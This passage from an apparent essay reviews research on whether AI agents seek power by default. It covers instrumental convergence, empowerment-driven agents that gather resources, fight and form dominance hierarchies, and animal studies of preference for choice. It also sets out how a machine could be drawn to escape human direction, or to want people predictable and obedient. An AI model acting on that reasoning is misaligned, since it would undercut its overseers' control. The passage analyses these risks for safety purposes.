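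Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He defines three versions of instrumental convergence, which differ in strength, and thinks the idea is right in an important way, but he finds that it often predicts nothing. If one option might bring a machine more money and another more time, and neither clearly gives it more power, we can't predict its choice from a general tendency to seek power. He expects better predictions where a machine could get absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the situation that people worry about most. This makes sense, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is. The argument is weakest for the everyday choices of a limited machine.

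### Machines that want nothing but control

Researchers have also built programs whose only goal is empowerment, meaning influence over what they later observe. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues estimate empowerment by counting skills. If an agent can carry out eight skills with clearly different results from where it is, its empowerment is at least log₂ 8, or three bits. One part of the program learns the skills, and another learns to reach places where many skills are possible.

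The simplest tests used a simulated four-legged "ant" in a walled arena. The ant walked to the centre, away from the walls, when empowerment covered its own body and position. When empowerment covered only the position of a ball, the ant went to the ball and kicked it in various directions.

The researchers also tested the agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, without giving it any of the game's rewards. It gathered wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it learned to build a shelter out of plants and tables, and it dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. It reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that also relied on internal rewards. Another agent, rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but not to make more complex things.

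An agent that wants only control may therefore collect resources and protect itself. This reverses the usual instrumental argument, because the agent uses wood and tools to gain control rather than seeking control as a means to something else. But Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, partly because an agent seeking empowerment over its own health might learn skills that damage its health. An agent that wants many ways to change its inventory will collect things, so the gathering is less surprising than the shelter and the fighting.

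*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent driven by empowerment may get stuck playing with one object that it can put into many different states, as some people do with computer games. Other agents can disrupt this play by making the results of its actions less predictable, which lowers its empowerment. Its empowerment can stay high if they behave predictably or submissively. Such an agent would therefore have a reason to want the people around it to be predictable, and perhaps obedient.

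In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two mechanically connected agents each maximised their own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but formed a dominance hierarchy when one was stronger. This is worrying if machines become much more capable than people, though the agents were very simple and had no other goals.

### From two keys to human direction

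A pigeon's mild preference for a second key, which one bad option can reverse, is weak evidence that a machine would resist human direction. A machine that resists direction acts against what someone wants, often at some risk to its other goals. A pigeon that pecked for the free choice was only taking one of two options the experimenters had offered it. The monkeys are a closer comparison for a machine built on mammalian circuits, and on average they were content to let a computer set the order of their tasks, as long as it was the order they usually chose.

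The best reply is that a slight preference could have much larger effects in a machine. A pigeon that slightly prefers one key still sometimes pecks the other, but a machine that always takes the option it values most would decide for itself whenever the alternatives were otherwise equal, even if it preferred this only slightly. Thousands of copies would all share the same preference.

This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the percentage of pecks. But such a small preference is also easy to outweigh. If deciding for itself is worth 10% more reward to the machine, 11% more for accepting direction will make it accept every time. Developers would have to know about the preference and make sure the extra reward applied wherever it mattered, which could be difficult in situations they hadn't foreseen.

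The instrumental reason for seeking control is harder to outweigh because it grows with what the machine could achieve. If a machine could get a thousand times as much of what it wants by escaping human direction, it won't stay for an 11% bonus. This holds even if it has no taste for control, so finding that animals lack such a taste would not mean the machine is safe.
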